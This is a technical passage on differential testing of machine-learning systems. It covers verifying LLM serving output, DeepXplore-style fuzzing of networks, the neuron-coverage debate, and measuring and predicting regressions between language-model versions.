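Log probabilities don't show whether the software then chose a token correctly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the chosen tokens as well. Their method relies on the fact that many serving programs sample by adding a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score zᵢ and taking the token with the highest total. With numbers from a suitable distribution, this gives exactly the probabilities in the usual formula. If a trusted copy of the model uses the same random seed, it generates the same numbers and should choose the same token. When the service returned token t, its error is

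d = maxᵢ (zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (zₜ + T·gₜ)

Suppose the temperature is 1, the scores of two tokens are 5 and 3, and the random numbers are −0.5 and 0.2. The totals are 4.5 and 3.2, so a correct service returns the first token and d is 0. If a service returns the second token, d is 1.3. Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so it produces very small values of d.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between correct systems. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling fault that chose 1% of tokens at random from the 2 or 32 most probable, ignoring the model's scores. They detected both versions easily on one model. On another, the simple average of d missed the milder version because correct systems on different GPUs already varied too much. Giving more weight to rare, large errors let them detect it.

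### Which comparison would have exposed each fault

Comparing token probabilities between TPUs and another platform on fixed prompts would have exposed the corrupted probabilities. If only one platform gives a Thai word a high probability in an English sentence, the difference far exceeds any reasonable tolerance. The error was occasional, so the test would need enough text to include it. If it affected one token in 10,000, about 30,000 tokens would give a 95% chance of including an affected token. The test should also report the largest differences, since an average over thousands of correct tokens would hide a few bad ones.

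To catch the compiler fault, the tester would have to compare probabilities after the top-k step, because the model had computed them correctly and the software then dropped the most probable token. The test would also have to use the live service's batch sizes. Recording extra values could hide the fault, since it came and went with unrelated operations. Karvonen and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it needs only the finished text and the seed, and does the rest on another machine. A missing top token would usually give a large d.

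All of these comparisons would have missed the routing error if testers sent their prompts directly to the intended servers. The servers for long texts were a separate group, and testers would have no reason to send them short requests. To catch the error, testers would have to use the public service as customers do, and use it often. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, they would need about 370 separate conversations for a 95% chance of at least one reaching the wrong server. Longer conversations wouldn't help much, because follow-up messages usually stayed on the same server. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring compares groups of 24 hourly requests, and each group has about an 18% chance of including a misrouted request. Anthropic's plan to evaluate the live service continuously addresses this fault.

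When a comparison does find a difference, somebody still has to locate the cause. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, describe a tool that uses AI agents to match the parts of a serving program with those of a trusted reference, and then compares the values that the parts produce. It measures each difference against ordinary rounding:

R = ‖X_T − Y‖ / (‖X_R − Y‖ + ε)

Here X_T is the output of the program under test, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, Y is the reference's output at full precision, and ε prevents division by zero. If low precision alone moves the reference by 0.02 and the tested program is off by 0.03, R is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the program is off by 0.4, R is 20. The tool looks for the earliest part where R rises and stays high. Unlike a fixed tolerance, R adjusts for the rounding error each part normally causes.

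The tool's first suggestion was right for 80% of a set of real silent errors, and it found four new errors that developers confirmed. One of the older errors had lowered a Gemma 3 model's score on a common benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. But the tool examines only the model's code and its low-level kernels. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved cases and found that the largest share of causes, about 31%, was in the surrounding serving software.

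### Signals that work without a reference

Some faults are visible in the text itself. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs in five *inference engines*, programs that run trained language models: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They sorted the bugs into six symptoms, only one of which is a crash. A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the counts for the six symptoms add up to 932.

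| Symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Crash | 603 |
| Unexpected output | 122 |
| A feature fails | 107 |
| Abnormal speed or use of resources | 53 |
| The engine hangs | 35 |
| Silent internal error | 12 |

A tester who looked only for crashes would therefore miss more than 35% of the bugs. The small number of silent errors probably reflects which bugs people notice and report more than how common such errors are.

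In 102 cases the engine produced wrong text. Liu and colleagues looked at how people had recognized the problem even though a correct engine's output can vary. They found five signals:

- garbled characters (37 cases)
- text that makes no sense (20)
- output that differs between engines or settings with all randomness turned off (17)
- answers that are far too short or never end (15)
- repeated strings (13)

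Only the third test requires a comparison. The first would have caught the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, and it is close to the test that Anthropic added afterwards. However, the first test would not have caught cases where an ordinary English word replaced the most probable token.

Liu and colleagues tried these signals, together with crashes, on llama.cpp, using automatically generated combinations of settings. They found two bugs, a crash and an answer of the wrong length, which the developers confirmed and fixed. These checks need little enough compute to run on every answer, but they can only find obviously bad text. The DeepSeek model that lost 16.6 points on Ollama mostly produced ordinary-looking solutions to mathematics questions, yet more than a quarter of its final answers differed from the reference.

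## DeepXplore: searching for inputs on which models disagree

Unlike CRADLE, which runs one network on different software, *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares different networks that do the same job. In its self-driving car example, if one network steers left and the others steer right for the same camera image, at least one of them is probably wrong.

Accurate networks seldom disagree on ordinary inputs. Three of the networks that DeepXplore tests classify handwritten digits with accuracies of 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96%. The least and most accurate can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 2.71% of the test images. DeepXplore therefore starts from an ordinary input and changes it until the networks disagree.

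### What the search maximizes

The search starts from a *seed*, an input that all the networks assign to the same class c, such as "car". DeepXplore picks one network at random, number j, and looks for a changed input x that makes this objective as large as possible:

obj(x) = Σₖ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

The sum runs over all the networks except j, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first term grows as the other networks give "car" a higher probability, and the second grows as network j gives it a lower one. Without the first term, the search could turn the picture into something other than a car, and all the networks would change their answers together.

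The third part is the output of neuron n. Neurons are the small units that make up a network, and n is one that no test input has activated so far. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts, and in most of the experiments they were 1 and 0.1.

Pei and colleagues added the third part to make the tests more varied, since a search that only looks for disagreements may keep finding the same fault. They introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. It is modeled on code coverage, which is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested because nearly every input runs the same code. Ten random inputs ran every line of code for all 15 networks in the study, but activated at most 34% of the neurons in any of them.

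### One step with two small models

Like NNSmith, DeepXplore uses gradients to adjust the input, but it keeps the weights fixed. Each step changes every pixel in the direction that raises the objective:

x ← x + s · (gradient of obj at x)

where s is the step size. DeepXplore then runs all the networks on the new input and stops if they disagree.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 1. Two models each compute a score and answer "car" if it is above 0.5:

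- A(x) = 1.0x₁ + 0.2x₂
- B(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂

The seed is (0.5, 0.5). Both models give it a score of 0.6, so both output "car". If DeepXplore picks B as the model to change and λ₁ is 1, the objective is A − B = 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂. The objective has no third part because these models have no hidden neurons. The gradient is (0.6, −0.6), and a step of size 0.5 gives the image (0.8, 0.2). A's score is now 0.84 and B's is 0.48, so A still outputs "car" and B does not.

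Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes after every step and the search usually takes many steps. The calculation also doesn't show which model is right. That depends on whether a person would still call the new image a car.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

DeepXplore changes the gradient before each step so that the new input remains realistic. For images, Pei and colleagues used three kinds of constraint. The first changes only the lighting, making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the average of the gradient. The second allows changes only inside one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the camera. The third adds several tiny dark patches, like dirt on the lens.

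In the example above, the average of 0.6 and −0.6 is 0, so the lighting constraint would leave the image unchanged. No change in lighting could make these two models disagree, starting from this seed, because each model's weights sum to 1.2 and both scores would rise or fall together.

Constraints for other kinds of data are meant to keep a modified file working. For Android apps, DeepXplore could only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions. It could not delete any, because an app that lost a permission might stop working.

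The study's best-known example came from the lighting constraint. A self-driving car network correctly steered left at a bend, but it steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same image.

### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, starting from 2,000 seeds per network and using an ordinary laptop. The times are for the step size that worked fastest:

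| Data | Networks | Disagreements for each network | Time to find the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 0.19 s |
| Photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1.06 s |
| Road images | Three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 0.50 s |
| PDF files | Three malware detectors | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 0.16 s |
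| Android apps | Three malware detectors | 2,000 each | 7.65 s |

These are not counts of separate faults because, as Pei and colleagues point out, anyone can produce many such images with the same cause by making tiny changes to one of them. Compiler testers can deduplicate their results, but nobody had a way to do this for these images.

DeepXplore also tested the inputs as extra training data, adding 100 generated images to the 60,000 that the three digit-recognition networks had been trained on. It labelled each new image with the answer most of the networks gave, then trained the networks further. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random images or adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. The networks already scored above 98% on the standard test, so the larger improvements cannot be on that test.

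In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained one network on correctly labelled digits and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By searching for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. They traced the disagreement to its cause, but they knew in advance which two digits to look at.

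### Comparing a network with itself

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task, but *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one. DLFuzz compares the network's label for an image with its label for a slightly altered copy. If the change is too small for a person to see, both images should get the same label, so if the labels differ, at least one is wrong. Orion uses the same idea for compilers, and neither tool detects a mistake that affects both versions.

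DLFuzz also follows a gradient. It lowers the score of the current class, raises the scores of the four classes just behind it, and tries to activate ten chosen neurons. On six of DeepXplore's networks, with 20 images each, it generated on average 339% more images that changed the network's answer than DeepXplore did, and its changes were 90% smaller. It was usually faster, but on ResNet50, the largest network, it took 16.7 seconds per image, compared with 10.5 for DeepXplore. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 images by eye and found that each still showed the same thing.

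### Separating a network from its compressed version

Developers often shrink a network to run it on a phone, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is called *quantization*. The new version should behave like the old one, and it is harder for DeepXplore to find inputs on which such similar networks disagree. Pei and colleagues trained variants of LeNet-1 and counted the steps needed to find a first disagreement. The search took 257 steps on average when the training data differed by 10,000 images and 616 when it differed by 100. When the data differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

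Ordinary test data may also show no difference. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy whose numbers were shortened to 16 bits, and the two gave the same answer for all 10,000 test images. The tool then made random changes to test images and kept the altered images that put the network in a state unlike any earlier one. It found disagreements near about 70% of the images it tried. Random changes without this guidance found none in the same number of attempts.

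Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, aimed the search more directly. A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each class, and the boundaries of a compressed network lie very close to those of the original. The versions can disagree only in the thin strips between the two sets of boundaries. An image in such a strip is near a boundary, where the network's two leading classes have almost equal scores. DiffChaser therefore looks for images that make this gap as small as possible:

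gap(x) = T₁(x) − T₂(x)

where T₁ and T₂ are the highest and second-highest scores. Suppose the original network gives an image a score of 5.02 for "4" and 5.00 for "9". If compression lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the compressed network answers "9". The same shift would not matter for an ordinary image with scores of 9 and 2.

DiffChaser starts with 1,000 noisy copies of the seed image and uses a genetic algorithm, as Audee does, to mix and alter those with the smallest gaps. It needs a network's scores but not its weights, and it can work with the scores of only one of the two versions. Xie and colleagues compared it with the two earlier tools on 100 seeds, allowing each tool two minutes per seed. The table shows how often each tool found a disagreement:

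| Network | Weights shortened to 16 bits | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 | All | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | All | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 | All | 100% | 21% | 40% |

TensorFuzz did far better in its developers' own experiments, which shows how much such results depend on the network, the settings and the time limit. Still, settings alone are unlikely to explain a lead as large as DiffChaser's, and DeepXplore's designers did not build it for near-identical networks.

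Xie and colleagues also converted networks with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, the standard tools for Android and Apple devices. Conversion without shortening should leave a network's behaviour unchanged, but DiffChaser found disagreements for 4% to 18% of seeds with TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% with Core ML. The researchers suggest that the converters have faults or that the platforms round differently. Comparing outputs alone doesn't show which is the cause, and CRADLE's tolerance was meant to solve this problem.

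Later tools improved on DiffChaser. In one test, *DFLARE*, from *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), succeeded on every seed, while DiffChaser succeeded on 86.3%. For one compressed network and 500 seeds, DFLARE took 8.9 minutes and DiffChaser took 6.1 hours. *DiverGet* (2022) also reports more disagreements than DiffChaser, although DiffChaser found its first one sooner on one network.

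Numerical precision also matters for language models. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights at two precisions and found widespread differences in behaviour across several open models.

### Does neuron coverage track faults?

Neuron coverage became popular with researchers, who proposed many variants, but the evidence that it helps to find faults is poor. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term that raises coverage to two standard methods for making adversarial examples. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and examined how coverage related to three qualities of each set. These are the numbers of results, out of 64, that showed each relation:

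| Quality of the test set | Strong positive relation to coverage | Negative relation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more faults | 2 | 33 |
| Looks more natural | 1 | 44 |
| Spreads evenly over the possible answers | 3 | 21 |

A "fault" here is an altered image that makes the network give a wrong output, so the study doesn't directly measure disagreements between networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of a search, because raising it can make the test images worse in other ways, but they don't call it useless.

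The measure also depends heavily on its threshold. In a small example from the same paper, one network's coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples that accompanied it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven tool, and the networks' quality did not rise with coverage.

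Later measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC, which avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neurons' outputs vary. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Extra tests should never reduce coverage. NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed NLC by up to 10.42%.

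DeepXplore can find disagreements without the coverage term, however. Pei and colleagues ran it on the digit-recognition networks three times with the term and three times without. In every pair of runs, the search found more disagreements without the term (871 versus 776 in the first pair). With the term, the generated images were on average further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity. But an image far from its seed may still expose the same fault as another. The case against neuron coverage therefore weakens the claim that the tests are thorough but doesn't affect the comparison between networks.

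### Why the majority may be wrong

When one of three networks disagrees with the other two, Pei and colleagues take the majority's answer as the label. They argue that all the networks are unlikely to make the same mistake because people mostly design and train networks independently. They did not measure this, and their own networks were not very independent. The three networks that classify digits learned from the same 60,000 images, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 are two sizes of one design. If the training data contain few dark photographs, every network trained on that data may classify such photographs poorly.

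If a third network had been trained on the faulty data in the experiment with the mislabelled 9s, the two faulty networks would have outvoted the correct one. Majority voting worked well for the compilers tested with Csmith, but neural networks, including language models, are often trained on much the same data.

DeepXplore's objective makes the majority vote still weaker evidence of the correct label. It pushes one network to change its answer and the others to keep theirs, so the majority will usually give the seed's original label. Because the search largely produces this agreement, the vote adds little to the assumption that the change did not alter what the image shows. For example, if a dark rectangle covers the top bar of a handwritten 7, the network that switches to "1" may be giving the only sensible answer.

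If the goal is only for a compressed network to preserve the original network's behaviour, no vote is necessary, but a disagreement then doesn't show that compression made the network worse.

### Would users meet these inputs?

Searching for disagreements is close to making adversarial examples, and Xie and colleagues say that each of DiffChaser's inputs is also an adversarial example for at least one of the two networks. An important difference, according to Pei and colleagues, is that DeepXplore can make visible changes to an image, such as darker lighting, because it relies on the other networks for the answer. Someone making adversarial examples from a labelled image has to keep the changes tiny so that the label still applies. Visible changes let DeepXplore test conditions that a camera will meet in use, but its results depend on the majority of the networks.

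Whatever changes a search makes to its seeds, the share of seeds for which it succeeds is not a failure rate. Odena and Goodfellow's two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. If they disagreed on 0.03% of such images, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no disagreement in 10,000, so the true rate is probably below 0.03%. Yet for 70% of the images it tried, the search found a nearby image on which the versions disagreed. That 70% is compatible with a very low rate of disagreement on typical images because it counts images that have a disagreement somewhere close to them.

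The second figure will also be high for almost any two networks if the search is good enough, because some image lies between their decision boundaries unless the boundaries coincide exactly. DiffChaser's 100% is therefore strong evidence that DiffChaser works but weak evidence that the compressed network is bad. A developer who wants to know how often users will notice a change needs a sample of ordinary inputs, and a large one if the change is rare.

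Optimized inputs also need a correct answer. Odena and Goodfellow kept every altered image close to a real one because they considered disagreement on "out-of-domain garbage data with no true class" less interesting. They let each pixel change by at most 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to make a digit quite noisy, so even this limit doesn't guarantee that a person could read every image.

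Malware detectors are different because malware writers look for inputs that fool them. An attacker can add entries to an Android app's manifest, as DeepXplore did, so a detector's rare weak spot matters even if no ordinary app triggers it. DeepXplore's success against these detectors still overstates the danger from outsiders, because its search uses the detectors' weights, which an attacker would not normally have.

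## Comparing versions of a language model on questions with checkable answers

Developers usually measure the effect of an update to a language model by giving both versions a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The answers solve the oracle problem, so developers can count how many questions each version gets right. Two versions with similar totals can still get different questions right, which only a question-by-question comparison shows.

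### Negative flips

Suppose the old version of a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new version answers 760. The results might break down like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 120 | 180 |

The 60 questions that only the old version got right are *negative flips*, and the 120 that only the new version got right are *positive flips*. The update is a clear improvement overall, but not for someone who relied on those 60 answers.

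Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* as the share of all test inputs that are negative flips, which is 60/1,000, or 6.0%. Later researchers often divide by the number of questions the old version got right, which gives 60/700, or 8.6%. The second figure is the chance that a currently correct answer will be wrong after the update. The two can differ widely on a hard benchmark, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

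Negative flips occur even when nobody has tried to change a model. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the photographs. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would make about 5% of the answers go from right to wrong without improving accuracy. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in text classifiers built on Google's language model BERT. Retraining with a different random seed changed accuracy by less than one percentage point but caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of the examples.

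Developers can reduce the negative flip rate during training. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on inputs that the old model got right. For two networks of the same design, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new network's error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

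Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American: *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

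Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-4's usual answer had changed from "prime" to "composite" between March and June, and neither version was testing for factors.

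Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 randomly chosen composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor used different composite numbers, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with this one. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in Chen and colleagues' range are divisible by 2 or 5, which the last digit shows. If the March version was still about 98% accurate on primes, it must have recognized about 70% of the composites. It could have done this mostly by spotting the easy ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor had removed.

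Another test in the revised paper suggests what had changed. A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in short ranges:

| | March GPT-4 | June GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 35.2% |
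| Prompt doesn't ask for it | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction, the two versions did about equally poorly. With it, the March version wrote out its reasoning, about 2,160 characters on average, but the June version wrote only about 10. Most of the drop therefore came from the June version not following the instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its *behaviour*, which developers often adjust afterwards. A lower score on one prompt shows that behaviour has changed, but a tester would have to try other prompts to show that the capability is gone.

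The programming result depended on whether the comparator removed formatting from the answers. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, which make it display neatly on a web page but stop it from running, so testing the answers unchanged showed a large regression. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% of the March ones, though this improvement is only nine problems and could be partly chance.

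The first comparison was a false positive if the question was whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But the prompt had asked for only the code, so the regression was real for any company that fed GPT-4's answers straight into other software, because its product would have stopped working. Whether a disagreement counts as a fault therefore depends on the specification.

### Separating real changes from noise

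A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so some changes between versions come from sampling rather than the update. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Between the March and June versions, 27% of its answers changed. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference.

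Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to do the same for each question, using a method from clinical psychology. Therapists use the *Reliable Change Index* to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's own imprecision would explain. Cacioli asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, the index is

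RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

where p is the share of the ten answers that are correct and S is an estimate of how much that difference varies by chance. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two small models from Meta, S was 0.085. A question that went from five correct answers to eight has an index of 0.3/0.085 = 3.5, which counts as a reliable improvement. One that went from five to six has an index of 1.2, which does not.

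Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, with no reliable change on the other 79%, so the overall gain was a small difference between much larger gains and losses. Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing better on 15.3% of questions and worse on 12.7%. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics and Qwen 3 did worse in law, which the total scores don't show.

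Cacioli also checked how well a single answer per version at temperature zero identifies these changes for Llama. Of the 329 questions that flipped in this test, 83 showed no reliable change over ten answers. The test also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Comparing one answer per version can therefore count many flips that are noise and miss many real changes.

These figures are less exact than they look, because Cacioli uses the same S for every question. A model's score varies far more between runs on a question it gets right half the time than on one it always gets right. On the first kind of question, two sets of ten answers from an unchanged model will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, and a difference of two is enough to count as a reliable change on the index. Cacioli reports even more change when S is estimated separately for easy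 and hard questions. But when he shuffled the version labels at random, up to 299 Qwen questions could appear to get worse by chance, more than the 254 he had counted. He also gives two different counts of changed questions for Llama, 426 and 591. The finding that gains and losses nearly cancel out is better supported than the exact number of either.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

A developer who could predict the negative flips could send those questions to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that software can compute while the models run. They studied five updates, each within one model family: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. A sixth, Llama 2 to 3, served as a boundary case because the new model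 was so much stronger.

Negative flips were common in all three kinds of task. The table gives them as a share of the questions that the old version got right, for the five main updates:

| Task | Benchmark | Negative flips | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU-Pro | 25–29% | New version's confidence |
| Multiple choice | GPQA | 29–47% | New version's confidence |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 3–24% | New version's confidence |
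| Harder mathematics | MATH | 5–55% | Differences between versions |
| Programming | HumanEval | 10–25% | Differences between versions |
| Programming | MBPP | 10–14% | Differences between versions |

Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro and still got a quarter of the predecessor's correct answers wrong.

Some of the signals can be computed from a single version. The main signal of this kind is *confidence*, the probability a model gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log probability of its tokens. Others are the difference in score between the top two options and a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the question.

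The remaining signals compare the versions. For multiple choice, Sheng and Lu measured how far apart the two versions' probabilities for the options were. For longer answers they used, among others, *likelihood drift*. The new version writes an answer of n tokens, and both versions then compute how probable each token yₜ is:

D = (1/n) Σₜ [log p_new(yₜ) − log p_old(yₜ)]

If the tokens have an average log probability of −0.2 under the new version and −0.9 under the old one, D is 0.7. A large D means the old version would have been unlikely to write that answer. Sheng and Lu also compared the two versions' internal states and the probabilities they gave to other possible tokens at each step.

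They scored each signal by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip ranks above a randomly chosen question that did not flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They then checked whether adding a signal improved on the new version's confidence alone.

No signal was best everywhere. Confidence worked best on multiple choice and simple mathematics. On the harder mathematics, likelihood drift and the similar comparison of token probabilities improved on confidence for three of the five updates, and they helped most often on programming. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works when everything depends on one choice, and works less well on programs because a program can look fluent throughout and still contain one wrong line. Combining several comparisons between versions rarely did better than the best single one.

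These tests covered only the questions that the old version had answered correctly, which a developer can't identify without an answer key. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of the new version's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence is a sign of a wrong answer, but the old version also got many of those questions wrong, so those errors are not regressions.

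Directly comparing the two versions' probabilities also worked less well on the full set of questions. Its AUROC was 0.94 to 1.00 on questions that the old version got right, where a high score is almost guaranteed because any change of answer is a regression. It fell to 0.67–0.77 over all the questions, because a changed answer could also be a repair or a different wrong answer. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3, the published figures imply about 430 repairs and 365 regressions on MMLU-Pro, so most changed answers were not regressions, even before counting changes from one wrong answer to another. Google's engineers had the same trouble telling intended changes from accidental ones in ordinary software.

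Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version, in three combinations of update and benchmark. The better risk signal in each combination caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips. But the old version also got some of those questions wrong when the new version would have got them right, and only one combination showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems. Sheng and Lu had also picked the signals after seeing the results, which a developer could not do.

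All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none reasoned at length before answering. The programming results are particularly uncertain. For each update, the old version solved only 43 to 125 of the HumanEval problems, and only 10 to 17 of those flipped. Each flip was also judged from a single answer per version, which Cacioli's results suggest is a noisy measure. Most of the signals require access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders could not use them on a model available to them only through a company's service.

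### When versions agree on a wrong answer

Comparing versions finds nothing when both make the same mistake, and two versions of one language model often fail together. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 got 1,755 of 3,000 questions wrong and Qwen 3 got about 1,690 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both fail on about

1,755 × 1,690 / 3,000 ≈ 990

questions. Sheng and Lu's figures imply that they both failed on about 1,330. Some questions are simply hard for any model of this size, which would produce part of the excess without any shared training. Either way, the tester sees fewer of the errors. If both versions are wrong but pick different options, the comparison still flags the question, and Sheng and Lu don't report how often that happened.

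Chen and colleagues' results on a medical licensing exam put a lower limit on how often two versions of GPT-4 failed in the same way. The March version answered 86.6% of the questions correctly and the June version 82.4%, and their answers differed on 12.2%. The two versions therefore matched on 87.8% of the questions, but both were right on at most 82.4%, so on at least 5.4% they gave the same wrong answer or both gave no usable one. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 2.4% of the questions, and not always with the same wrong answer.

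The unrelated compilers in the Csmith tests never produced the same wrong result, but two versions of a language model may share most of their training data, and the newer one may start from the older one's weights. Errors in that data are likely to cause wrong answers from both.

Using models from different companies removes some of these links, but the models still learn from much of the same public text. The same parts of a task may also be hard for all of them, as they were for Knight and Leveson's students and for Ron and colleagues' coding agents.

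### A second model as a warning sign

Disagreement between models can be useful even when nobody has the correct answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) focuses mainly on confident errors, which a model's own confidence cannot reveal. In one example, Llama 3 answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model given the question and this answer assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests the answer may be wrong.

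They measure this with *cross-model perplexity*, where pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to each of the answer's n tokens:

CMP = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log pₜ)

For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, CMP is 2. If the last probability is 0.02 instead, CMP is about 5.8. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

On MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice benchmark than MMLU-Pro, CMP detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The best result Gorbett and Jana highlight used Qwen to check OLMo, a model of similar size from a different developer, the Allen Institute for AI. The AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50, no better than chance, for OLMo's own uncertainty.

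The second model did not always help. When Qwen checked Llama 3's answers to trivia questions that came with a reference text, CMP scored 0.77, but Llama's own perplexity scored 0.89. On school mathematics, CMP scored between 0.65 and 0.70 for the pairs that Gorbett and Jana highlight. On MMLU, they found no relation between how well CMP worked and how much better the second model was than the first, and they suggest that using a different kind of model matters more than using a stronger one. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 15 pairs of models, and CMP also did well, at 0.84, when a larger Qwen model checked a small one.

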